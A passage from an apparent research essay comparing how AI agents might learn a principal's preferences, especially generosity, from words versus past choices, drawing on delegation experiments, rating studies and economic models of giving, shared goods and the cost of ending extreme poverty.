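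In Ellis and Huang's first 13 gambles, people had four chances to make such a reversal. The two agents did about equally well for people who made none. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent given the instruction by 4.1 points and that of the agent given the choices by 2.6. A person who treats certain money as special can act on that feeling without being able to describe it. Generosity may be similar, because gifts depend so much on who is asking and what the alternatives are.

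People were also poor judges of which agent served them better. Learning from choices worked better for 46% of them, learning from words worked better for 28%, and it made no difference for the rest. Among those for whom it did make a difference, 56% picked the better agent when asked which one they wanted to use, a result that could easily be due to chance. Letting people decide how an agent learns about them would therefore not ensure that it learns well.

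Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both the choices and the instruction. The two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of its conflicting cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own.

The earlier results imply that Claude relied too much on the words, at least for predicting choices. Each gamble had two options, so whenever the single-source agents disagreed, one of them was right. To be three percentage points more accurate overall, the agent given only the choices must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements, since 25% × (56% − 44%) = 3%.

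Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favours words because Anthropic trains it on written principles, while OpenAI relies on human ratings. This is only a guess, because OpenAI also trains its models on written rules. But an AI agent might treat a household that says $5,000 and gives $300 differently depending on which company's model it runs on, even though the household never chose between the two standards.

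### What raters ask for and what they reward

Lottery choices are simple enough that an agent can learn something from two of them. Conversations with a chatbot are more varied, and both words and past judgements have proved much less useful there. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the PRISM data, collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

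Up to four models answered each opening request, so Chen and colleagues could compare answers to the same request. The table shows the change in rating associated with a typical increase (one standard deviation) in each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating | Did the survey ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 | No |
| Relevance to the request | +3.7 | Yes, as helpfulness |
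| Lists and headings | +1.9 | No |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 | No |
| Cautions and caveats | About 0 | Yes, as safety |

Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but cautious wording did not affect how they rated the texts. More generally, people who said a quality was very important did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature that represented it.

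These measures were crude. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, stated priorities did predict ratings. People who said they cared most about facts gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual. They had described something they valued, but an AI could learn little from their descriptions about how to write an answer they would like.

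Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. If the same holds for charitable giving, an agent would learn far more from "send $100 a month to a malaria charity" than from "we care about the poor".

The ratings may reflect mistakes. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual. If a woman wants facts and treats length as a sign of them, an AI that learns from her ratings will pad its answers. Her words are then the better guide to what she wants, because an AI that follows them will check its sources. But longer answers may also contain more facts, and Chen and colleagues measured only an association between length and perceived factuality.

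Information about a person, whether from their words or their choices, did little to improve predictions of which answers they would prefer. A model of what raters in general like ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the person's stated priorities made no detectable improvement, nor did adding weights learned from their other ratings. Their written feedback added 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information, while a better model of raters in general added 1.11 points.

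People differed in lasting ways, most of all in how much they liked long answers. But most had only about six conversations, too few to measure one person's taste reliably. An agent with so little evidence has to treat its principal much like everyone else. For example, a typical household makes few gifts to people abroad in a year, so an agent could easily mistake an unusually generous principal for an average one.

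### Feeds built from what users say

Social media companies already have vast records of behaviour and use people's clicks to decide what to show them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

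One participant had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and was then shown a great many more. People like posts for many reasons, but the feed had treated the like as a request for similar posts.

In interviews, the participants chose an imaginary user, said what that user's feed should achieve, and arranged 15 posts accordingly. They found these feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that ranked the same posts by engagement. The feeds also kept a similar mix of political views, which is some evidence against the worry that people who control their feeds will shut out opposing opinions.

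This is weak support for following what people say. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people whose clicks matched what they wanted. The participants were judging their own work, which they had made for somebody else. They compared it with a feed that reflected the general public's behaviour, so it was not a fair test of what an AI could learn from the participants' own clicks.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports a larger test in which people judged feeds made for them. Among those interviewed about what they wanted, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed and 29% preferred the baseline. When people instead set out their preferences in a structured form, the result was nearly a tie, 33% to 28%. Words seem to work better when somebody asks follow-up questions, which fits Ellis and Huang's finding that people leave a lot out when they write alone.

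### What counts as a right answer

These studies used different tests of whether an AI had understood someone. *Compass* (2026), for example, describes a video feed that users steer by saying what they want to see more of. It measures alignment as the share of watched videos that matched those requests.

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Matching the person's later choices | 74% from choices, 71% from words |
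| *Compass* | Matching what the person had asked to see | 49% with *Compass*, 20% with a baseline system |
| *Social Media Feed Elicitation* | The person preferring the feed | 48% for the interview feed, 29% for the baseline |

AI predicted people's later choices better from their past choices, but their words were a better guide to what they had asked for. Ellis and Huang's experiment shows that past choices predict future choices slightly better than a short instruction does. The experiment can't show that an agent ought to do what its principal would have done, because that is one of its assumptions. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when she is impatient or wants to make a good impression.

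For gambles the assumption is fairly harmless, because a lottery affects only the person who picks it and few people have moral views about which to pick. Even so, some people seem not to want an agent that imitates them. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were happy to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it aimed for the highest average payout. Noticeably fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to follow the preferences shown in their past choices, even though it also avoided obviously bad options. They may have thought the first algorithm would choose better than they did, or found it easier to understand.

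For charitable giving, a high rate of correct predictions can be misleading. The woman in the earlier example gives to one in ten of the appeals she receives. An agent that always predicts a refusal, and so never gives, will be right 90% of the time. An agent that gives to three appeals in ten, including the one she would have chosen, will be right only 80% of the time. The first agent scores higher on the measure used for lotteries, even though it gives nothing to the charity she would have supported.

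### What people think an AI should give

Researchers can instead ask people what an AI ought to do when it divides money for someone. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 British adults about a dictator game with £10. Half judged a decision made by a person, and half judged one that the person had delegated to a language model. Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, from giving the stranger nothing to giving the full £10, and could earn 50p for matching the most common rating.

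People rated an equal split the most appropriate in both cases. But they judged the AI more harshly than the human for the same decision in eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one. The difference was larger for splits that favoured the person with the money.

This creates a problem for an agent that copies its principal. People in dictator games give away about 28% of the money on average, according to a review cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). An agent that gave away £2.80 out of £10 would be acting as a typical principal does, but giving much less than people consider right. It would also attract more disapproval than the principal would for doing the same thing.

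Because of the 50p, however, the British participants were reporting what they expected others to say, not giving instructions to an agent. Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but didn't want to ride in one. Someone may likewise think that AI agents should split money equally and still tell her own agent to keep most of it.

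If she tells the agent nothing, it has to fall back on some default. Einwiller and colleagues had eight language models play the dictator game, and most tended to split the money equally. Those that departed from an equal split usually gave away more than half. Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. Google's Gemini gave away much more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

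The models were older and were deciding about money described as their own, so an agent spending a customer's savings might behave differently. But defaults can matter more than anything the agent learns about the person it acts for. In the lottery experiment, an agent with no personal information was already right 65% of the time. In charitable giving, an equal split would take $50,000 from a household that earns $100,000, ten times what the household says it should give.

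### Handing a gift to an AI

Several experiments have let people delegate real decisions about other people's welfare. In the largest, reported in *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) offered participants a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers supplied the money and carried out one decision in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision, to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others.

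In samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% of participants delegated the decision when they could hand it to an AI, and 18.3% did when they could hand it to a person. Those who found the decision very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy. Participants were also more willing to use the AI when the donation was real, and in that case they rated its moral abilities more highly. Hüholt and Szech think some people persuade themselves that the AI is competent because they want to be rid of the responsibility.

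Participants who delegated gave the AI no instructions. The AI was a neural network trained mainly on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. So a person might delegate her giving to an AI precisely because she doesn't want to work out what she prefers, and the AI would then have neither her words nor her choices to follow.

The evidence is mixed on whether delegation makes people more generous when their own money is at stake. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to share and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer. About 35% did so, although it took longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But people with more concern for others were more likely to use it, which makes it harder to attribute the smaller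 gifts to selfish people choosing the AI.

RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports the opposite in early results from Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. Their participants controlled an AI by setting its rules or goals, choosing its training data or writing a prompt. In the dictator game, people were more generous through an AI than when they played directly. In three other games, where the outcome also depended on the other player's choices, delegation made them less cooperative.

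The way people instruct an AI can also change what they ask it to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people could profit from a false report. About half stayed honest when they chose the AI's training data, but over 84% were dishonest when they only had to set a goal, perhaps because a goal let them profit without spelling out a lie. If giving works the same way, a household might give less with a vague instruction such as "be sensible with our money" than if it had to name an amount.

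People might also give less through an agent because they miss the satisfaction of deciding for themselves. Butera and Houser tested this before the current generation of AI by letting people delegate real donations to better-informed others. Control over the decision seemed to play only a small role in encouraging people to give.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments compares how well an AI learns someone's generosity from words and from choices, and no other experiment seems to. Terrucha and Köbis come closest, but the results reported so far show how generous people were when giving through an AI, not whether the AI gave what each person wanted.

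*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a study in which people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first stated a non-binding preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made the real decision. According to the paper's full title, neither kind of advice changed how people used the money. Researchers could extend this design by adding one agent that acts on the first stated preference and another that acts on a record of earlier gifts.

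A full test would have each person divide real money a dozen times between herself and charities that help people nearby, poor people abroad, future generations or farmed animals. She would also write an instruction and answer an AI's questions about it, knowing that an agent might spend her money based on what she wrote. Half the participants would write before choosing and half afterwards, in case one task affects the other. The agents would then face new decisions, with larger sums, unfamiliar causes and much cheaper ways to help.

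The researchers would need to judge the agents in more than one way. They could compare each agent's gifts with those the person makes in private, measuring the difference in pounds so that an agent that never gives can't score well by predicting refusals. They could also show her both agents' decisions, unlabelled, and ask which she would rather have carried out. A week later they could ask again, after giving her accurate information about what the money would achieve and time to think.

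Suppose the agent that learned from a person's choices gives £4 to a malaria charity, and the agent that learned from her words gives £20. She gives £5 herself, but a week later says she would rather have given £20. Comparing the agents with what she gave favours her choices, while comparing them with what she later said favours her words. No experiment can settle which comparison should count, but this one could show how often they conflict. People might also side with their words when the money goes to the poor and with their choices when it goes to chickens, in which case a single rule for all of a principal's giving would be a mistake.

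## Economic models: what a faithful AI would buy for richer people

All the surveys, accounts and votes described so far come from people with today's incomes. If AI makes the households it serves far richer, an agent will have to infer how a household wants to spend $10 million a year from what that household said and did when it had $100,000 a year.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicts that people made richer by AI would spend their money much as they do now. He argues that if developers learn to make AI that does what people want, the main effect will be to multiply the wealth of the people alive at the time, most of whom will spend it on themselves, their families and their friends. He cites government figures from 2019 in which gifts and charity made up 3.1% of a typical American household's spending. People are already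 many times richer than their ancestors, and in his view the extra wealth hasn't made them exceptionally selfless.

A company could instead build an AI that pursued everyone's good. Barnett expects few people to buy it, since someone who hires a worker generally wants the work done for their own benefit. This is a good reason to expect AI to be faithful to its principal, but a weaker reason to expect selfish spending, because a household that wanted to give away half its income would also prefer an agent that followed its wishes.

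### Whether people run out of things to buy for themselves

The usual reply to Barnett is that people satisfy their selfish wants first and then have money left over. A family's tenth car adds almost nothing to its comfort, but the thousandth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first. Forethought accepts a version of this argument. If the value of spending on oneself falls faster than the value of giving, a sufficiently rich person with even a weak wish to do good will spend nearly everything on doing good. One of Barnett's readers asked why, if each person owned a large part of a solar system, less than 1% of it couldn't meet 99% of their selfish desires.

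Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish wants can run out. If they did, people today should have weaker consumer wants than people centuries ago, and he had seen no strong case that they do. His reader thought most people were not yet rich enough for that to happen.

The evidence on giving supports Barnett, at least for the incomes people have now. Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, found that better-off American households are more likely to give and give larger amounts. But households at most income levels give about 2% of their income, according to The NonProfit Times' *Episode 27*, a podcast interview with Priday, which adds that the share rises with wealth. Many older studies found that the poorest and richest Americans give a larger share than those in the middle. *The U-Shaped Charitable-Giving Curve* (2024) notes that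 scholars still dispute whether that pattern is real.

Barnett would predict a flat share, but his reader would also predict one for people who haven't yet run out of things to buy. Their predictions differ mainly at incomes that few people have ever had.

### The household at 100 times its income

Suppose AI raises the household's income from $100,000 to $10 million a year and prices stay the same. The simplest assumption is that the household keeps giving the same share of its income. Its agent would then give $30,000 a year if it followed the donation record, $100,000 if it followed the vote, and $500,000 if it followed what the household said it ought to give.

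Now suppose instead that the household's selfish wants run out. A simple utility function with this property is

ln(*x*) + *a*·*g*

where *x* is what the household spends on itself, *g* is what it gives, and *a* is how much it values each dollar given. An extra dollar for itself is worth 1/*x*, which shrinks as *x* grows, while an extra dollar given is always worth *a*. The household therefore spends on itself until 1/*x* has fallen to *a*, which happens when *x* is 1/*a*, and gives away everything above that.

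In the donation record, the household gives $300 and keeps $99,700, so 1/*a* is $99,700. With an income of $10 million a year, it would still keep $99,700 and give away the other $9,900,300, or about 99%. The table shows the same calculation for the other two measures, treating the $1,000 tax as if it were a gift.

| What the agent follows | Amount now | At $10 million, with fixed shares | At $10 million, if selfish wants run out |
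|---|---|---|---|
| Donation record | $300 | $30,000 | $9,900,300 |
| Vote | $1,000 | $100,000 | $9,901,000 |
| Stated duty | $5,000 | $500,000 | $9,905,000 |

With fixed shares, an agent that follows the household's stated preferences gives $470,000 more than one that follows its revealed preferences. If selfish wants run out, the difference is only $4,700. But switching from the first assumption to the second raises giving by more than $9 million in every row. Even an agent that had settled whether to follow stated or revealed preferences would not know whether to give away 0.3% of the household's income or 99%, because both assumptions fit the $300 perfectly.

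The two functions predict different responses to a pay rise. If the household's income went up by $1,000, it would give $3 more with fixed shares and the entire $1,000 with the other function. Hardly any household earning $100,000 gives away an entire raise, so the other function is wrong about most people at that income, and nobody should take the 99% as a forecast.

There are many possibilities in between. Suppose that whenever the household's spending on itself rises by 1%, its giving rises by *k*%. Fixed shares are the case where *k* is 1. A larger *k* means that the value of spending on itself falls faster than the value of giving. Starting from the $300 donation, the household would give these amounts at $10 million a year:

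| *k* | Gift | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 0.3% |
| 1.3 | $118,000 | 1.2% |
| 2 | $1.95 million | 20% |
| 3 | $7.13 million | 71% |

The American spending survey gives a rough estimate of *k*. In 2024 the richest fifth of households spent about four times as much as the poorest fifth and made more than six times the cash contributions, which implies a *k* of about 1.3. On that basis the household would give away a little over 1% of its income. But the estimate compares different people rather than following the same people as they grow richer. It also extrapolates from a fourfold difference in spending to a hundredfold one, so a modest error in *k* changes the answer a lot.

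People's wants might also run out suddenly at some higher income, such as $1 million a year. The household would then give away very little now and most of its $10 million income later. Records of ordinary households can't rule this out, but records of the very rich are more useful. Someone with $1 billion that earns 5% has an income of $50 million, five times the household's new income, yet billionaires seem to give away only about 6% to 11% of their income while they are alive. Most of them have evidently not reached the point of giving away every additional dollar.

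An agent can ask the household what to do with each additional $100,000 as it arrives, instead of picking a formula in advance. It can treat each answer as better evidence than any extrapolation from the $300. The household's choices at incomes of $200,000 and $500,000 would also reveal a good deal about *k* long before its income reached $10 million.

### One ruler, ten billion people and a shared good

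In these calculations, the household decides alone. The votes on eggs and taxes suggested that people will pay for some things together that they won't pay for separately. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) works out what that could mean for very rich people.

The people in its model can buy three things. Basics, such as food, shelter and ordinary luxuries, become less valuable the more of them a person has. Private projects matter only to the person who pays for them and never lose their appeal. An example is running simulations of oneself. Finally, there is a shared good that everyone values a little, no matter who pays for it, such as new civilisations full of joy and friendship. If a person spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* on private projects, and everyone together spends *g* on the shared good, that person's utility is

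√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

So each person values a dollar spent on a private project five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Forethought compares three ways of dividing control over $100 trillion in spending.

If one ruler owns everything, the ruler buys basics until another dollar of them is worth no more than a dollar of private projects. An extra dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* is $400, so the ruler stops there. The remaining money, almost the entire $100 trillion, goes to private projects. The shared good gets nothing, because a dollar spent on it is worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the ruler.

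If ten billion people each own $10,000 and act separately, they all make the same calculation, and each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

If the ten billion people can bind themselves to act together, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives up, which adds $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. It is also worth more than another dollar spent on basics once a person has spent $100 on them. So everyone spends $100 on basics and puts the other $9,900 into the shared good.

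| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the model, each person's utility rises from 20 + 240 = 260 when people act separately to 10 + 495 = 505 when they act together. Everyone gains by their own standards, although nobody becomes more generous.

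In later comments, Barnett points to falling birth rates, saving habits and politics as signs that most people care much less about the distant future than about their own lives and families. If the model is roughly right about people, such evidence supports Barnett's prediction less strongly than it seems to. The people in the model care about the shared good less than almost anybody does, and they still end up spending 99% of their money on it. The outcome depends mainly on whether they can act together.

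When people buy separately, those who value a shared good slightly and those who don't value it at all both spend nothing on it, so an agent couldn't tell from their spending whether to propose a joint deal. It would have to ask its principal what she would want if everybody else paid too.

With fewer than five billion people, a joint dollar is worth less than a private one and the shared good gets nothing, but with slightly more people it gets nearly everything. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. At a ratio of a few thousand, a medium-sized town could have enough people to reach the threshold.

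### When acting together makes no difference

The effect disappears if the household gives a fixed share of its income. A household that gives 0.3% whatever a dollar of giving achieves will still give 0.3% under a deal that multiplies each dollar by ten billion. Forethought concedes that this matches how people behave today, since they rarely give much more after learning that charities do more good than they thought. Experiments on matching and rebates suggest the same, although the price changes in them were tiny by comparison.

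Forethought explains fixed shares by imagining two negotiators inside a person, one who cares only about private goods and one who cares only about shared goods. If extra money loses value for both in a similar way, they agree on a fixed split however rich the person becomes. If only the negotiator for private goods loses interest as spending rises, the share spent on shared goods grows with wealth. Forethought notes that in both cases the negotiator for shared goods cares about the person's own contribution, not the total that everyone gives, so other people's contributions don't affect the split. Someone who gives in order to have done his part, for example, may not be swayed at all by a promise that ten billion others will do theirs.

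Wealth can also be spread too widely if people can't cooperate. Suppose 100 people have $1 million between them and each has a utility of √*x* + √*g*, where *x* is private spending and *g* is the shared good, so both have diminishing returns. Forethought's formulas then give the following amounts.

| Who decides | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One ruler | $500,000 |
| 100 people, separately | About $9,900 |
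| 100 people, together | About $990,000 |

A ruler's private wants become less pressing as the ruler gets richer, so the ruler spends half the money on the shared good. If the money is divided among a hundred people, each has private wants to satisfy first and hopes the others will pay for the shared good. In this example, spreading the wealth helps the shared good only if people can act together.

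In other cases a ruler does better than even a cooperating public. Suppose each of the 100 people wants $5,000 for themselves and has no use for more. A ruler would keep $5,000 and spend $995,000 on the shared good. If the people care so little about the shared good that each would rather keep a dollar than contribute it, even when everyone else contributes too, they will take $5,000 each and spend the remaining $500,000 on it, whether they cooperate or not. The case for spreading power widely therefore depends on the shape of people's preferences, though this example doesn't justify dictatorship, since the ruler might have cared about something else entirely.

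People can gain from cooperating only when they share some goals but not all, because people who all want the same things will pay for them anyway, and people with no goals in common cannot cooperate.

### Getting ten billion people to pay

The model assumes that people can bind one another to pay, as a tax does. Private agents would need contracts, and the obvious contract lets each person promise to pay only if enough others promise too.

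Forethought modelled such a contract for 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent. Each signer pays $1, but only if at least 900 people sign. A successful contract therefore gives each signer at least $9 of benefit for $1. But someone who expects 900 others to sign does better by refusing, because she gets the benefit for free. When everyone reasons this way, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

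With 100 million people, the results are more extreme. If each person values the shared good a thousandth as much as private projects, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it a hundred-thousandth as much, success would still give every signer $900 of benefit for $1, but the chance of success is only 0.001%.

A contract that everyone must sign removes the temptation to leave paying to others, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. AI agents could help by reliably finding out who cares about the good and inviting only those people. Forethought sees a further problem. Anyone who expects an invitation could avoid paying by having her preferences altered beforehand so that she no longer cares about the good, and nobody would pay if everyone did this.

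Agents that faithfully serve their principals might make free-riding worse. If an agent can predict that 900 other people will sign, it serves its principal best, by her own standards, when it declines for her. Deciding for herself, she might have signed out of decency or because she hadn't thought it through, but the agent has no reason to act on either motive unless she has told it that she wants to do her share.

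Forethought considered several cleverer contracts and found similar problems, so it currently prefers governments that can tax people to pay for what they vote for. On this view, much of what faithful AI does for others would depend on whether its principals still share a government that can tax them.

Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, which requires no taxes or contracts. The universe may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as a given person does. If she pays for the shared good, that is evidence that they do too, even though she can't influence them. She can't free-ride, because keeping her money would be evidence that they keep theirs. Even a sole ruler would have this reason to give. But it would persuade only people who treat such evidence as a reason to act, and Forethought's writers disagree about how strong the effect would be.

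### Selfish wants that never run out

Private projects keep the ruler in Forethought's model from giving anything away, and they would have the same effect on the household. Suppose the household can buy something it never tires of, and values each dollar spent on that thing 1% more than a dollar given to strangers. At $10 million a year, it would spend about $9.9 million on the new thing and give nothing, because neither desire weakens with spending and so all of that money goes to whichever it values slightly more. If it valued the thing 1% less than giving, it would give the $9.9 million away.

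Forethought gives several examples of selfish wants like this. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, or build ever more shrines to themselves. Few people express such wants now, but nobody can buy these things, so spending records can't show who would. Stated preferences are the only evidence, and they are weak evidence about such unfamiliar purchases.

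People with insatiable wants might also come to control more of the world's wealth. Forethought expects them to accept gambles that others refuse, such as trading secure resources near Earth for a larger claim on distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy. Patient people who save and reinvest would also grow richer than people who spend. Some would be altruists saving to help more people later, but someone who wants a thousand years of pleasure has just as much reason to save.

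The opposite assumption, that extra giving never loses value, is reasonable for one household, because its gifts are tiny compared with the total need, but less reasonable when many households give at once. If ten million households each gave away $9.9 million a year, the total would be $99 trillion a year, and the last dollar would do far less for the poor than the first. Households that cared only about poverty might then stop giving, while those that wanted to create new happy lives could continue as long as there was room for more people.

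### Status

Some selfish wants depend on what other people have. If only one house on a street has a sea view and every bidder becomes 100 times richer, its price may also rise 100 times, so the winner would spend the same share of income on it as before. Economists call goods like this house positional goods. They are one reason to doubt that the amount of money a household considers enough would stay the same if all its neighbours became rich too.

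When people compete for a fixed number of houses, though, the money goes to the seller, who may give some of it away. More is lost when people compete by building things, because building uses up resources. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If both double their collections, they use twice the resources and neither gets ahead. Both would gain from a treaty or tax that limited the contest, so status competition is partly another coordination problem.

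A household that truly valued every dollar it gave away equally would drop out of these status contests early, because it would value a sea view less than the good the money could do elsewhere. The contests are therefore most likely to absorb the money of people whose wish to give is weak or fades quickly as they give more.

### Threats and bad shared goals

People who care about others can be blackmailed through that concern. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his wealth. If he pays, he has less to spend on animals. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer because he cared about them.

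A group that agrees on what it values also agrees on what it would hate, which may make the group easier to threaten. Forethought doubts that this would leave such a group worse off overall by its own standards. It thinks the danger is greater for people who care most about preventing terrible outcomes, since they bear the risk without gaining as much from the shared goods. An agent that seeks partners for a deal by advertising how much its principal would pay to help strangers also gives that information to anyone planning to threaten the principal.

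Barnett thinks that even without threats, people could spend 10% of their wealth on others and still do more harm than good with the other 90%, if making the things they buy for themselves causes enough suffering. One reply is that accidental harm should matter less as technology improves, because there will be cheaper ways to make the same goods without it. That is plausible for many products, but it assumes that the harmless method will be cheaper. Barnett gives a possible exception in AI systems, which might work better if they could suffer.

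Cooperation also increases spending on any goal people share, whether or not it is good, and people may not choose the most widely shared one. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on a good that everyone in the world values at 0.0001, compared with 1 for a private project. Joining with a billion compatriots raises the value of the national dollar to 10 million. Joining with all ten billion people raises the value of the global dollar to only 1 million, so the nationalist's agent should sign the national deal. Such preferences could be common, since most people in the large survey of 60 countries wanted their own government to put the poor at home first.

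Forethought would count some shared goals as having no value, such as leaving large parts of space as nature reserves, and others as bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed to one another's.

The arithmetic does not protect against them, however. Suppose that six billion of the model's ten billion people want wrongdoers punished harshly, and each values a dollar spent on this at 5 × 10⁻¹². If they act together, so that all the others match each person's dollar, that dollar is worth 0.03 to each of them, more than the 0.025 from a private project. Each would keep about $280 for basics and spend the rest on punishment, more than $58 trillion in total, even if the other four billion people were appalled.

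## Forecasts for the global poor and future people

In Forethought's models, the money a rich household gives away goes to one shared good. In reality, poor people abroad and future people would compete with many other uses for that money, and AI could also help or hurt them in ways that don't involve gifts. Forecasts about them include calculations from measured quantities, expert judgements, and scenarios that depend on something else happening first.

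### The price of ending extreme poverty

About 800 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2025, roughly two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Brookings' *End of extreme poverty*. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of ending most of it with cash payments, counting people as extremely poor if they live on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices.

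If officials knew how much every household consumed, they could lift everyone out of extreme poverty for 0.08% of world GDP a year. But household surveys usually reach at most one person in 10,000, so aid programmes have to guess who is poor from signs such as the material of a house's walls. Sahoo and colleagues used surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live, to train an algorithm that sets each household's payment from such signs. Some of the money goes to people who aren't poor, so cutting extreme poverty in these countries from 13% of the population to 1% would cost $211 billion a year, four times as much as with perfect information.

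They estimate that reducing the rate to 1% worldwide would cost $304 billion a year, which is 0.28% of world GDP, or 0.47% of the GDP of the OECD's mostly rich members. The world spends about eight times as much on alcohol. In the 2025 version of their paper, based on 23 countries, they estimated that the cost would be a similar share of world GDP.

This calculation assumes that a dollar given to a household raises its spending power by a dollar. The payments would average 16% of GDP in the countries studied, which now receive aid averaging 7% of GDP. Inflows that large could push up exchange rates, so each dollar would buy less. But one study in rural Kenya found that village economies grew by about $2.50 for every $1 of cash transfers. The calculation would be wrong if a country made the payments in full and far more than 1% of its people were still below the line.

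An agent would also need a carefully worded goal. Suppose a household told its agent to get as many people as possible out of extreme poverty. If the agent had perfect information and took this literally, it would pay people just below the poverty line, who are the cheapest to lift over it, and give the poorest nothing. Sahoo and colleagues instead minimise the total amount by which people fall short of the line, which directs more money to the poorest. They found that, with realistic information, this also reduced the number of poor people at least as cheaply as targeting that number directly.

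### What donations, votes and survey answers would supply

For the household that earns $100,000 a year, 0.47% is $470. Its $300 donation is less than that, the $1,000 tax it voted for is about twice that, and the $5,000 it says it ought to give is more than ten times that.

The same comparison can be made for real people. Giving USA estimates that private American donors gave $33.02 billion to international affairs in 2025, about 0.11% of American GDP. No rich country has held a referendum on ending world poverty, so the closest substitute for a voting record is elected governments' spending on aid, which the OECD puts at 0.26% of donor countries' income.

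As evidence of stated preferences, Sahoo and colleagues report a survey from early 2026 by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone. In nine OECD countries, 73.5% of respondents supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their GDP to governments in poor ones. Support was 70.7% when the money would go directly to people. Asked to suppose that extreme poverty would end if everyone in rich countries donated 0.5% of their income, 59.5% said they would personally donate that much.

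The table counts GDP as income and divides each amount by the 0.47% needed. If the 59.5% of people who said they would donate each gave 0.5% of their income, they would raise 0.2975% of total income, or 63% of the cost. The last column assumes that rich countries become ten times richer and give the same share as before, while the cost stays at $304 billion.

| Source of the money | Share of rich-country income | Share of the cost met now | With ten times the income |
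|---|---|---|---|
| Donations at the American rate | 0.11% | 23% | 230% |
| Government aid | 0.26% | 55% | 550% |
| Those who say they would donate 0.5% | 0.30% | 63% | 630% |
| The 0.5% policy most people support | 0.50% | 106% | 1,060% |

The figures for donations and aid are upper limits, because they count every dollar as new cash for extremely poor people. Much of the money now pays for other things, and Sahoo and colleagues assume that nobody would cut existing programmes to fund the payments. The promised donations may also be too high. If people overstate what they would give by a factor of three, as the highest pooled estimate of hypothetical bias suggests, they would actually give 0.10% of income, about what donations already supply.

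The choice of standard matters at today's incomes, because agents that followed their principals' donations would cover at most a quarter of the cost, while agents that could carry out the policy people say they support would cover all of it. If incomes were ten times as high, even donations would cover the full cost, provided that 43% of the money reached extremely poor people as cash.

This forecast would fail if people gave a smaller share as they became richer, as Americans have done since 2000, or if they came to expect more for the poor. At the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars, the cost in the 34 countries is 64% higher. If the same is true worldwide, ending extreme poverty would take about 0.77% of OECD GDP, more than the 0.5% policy would raise.

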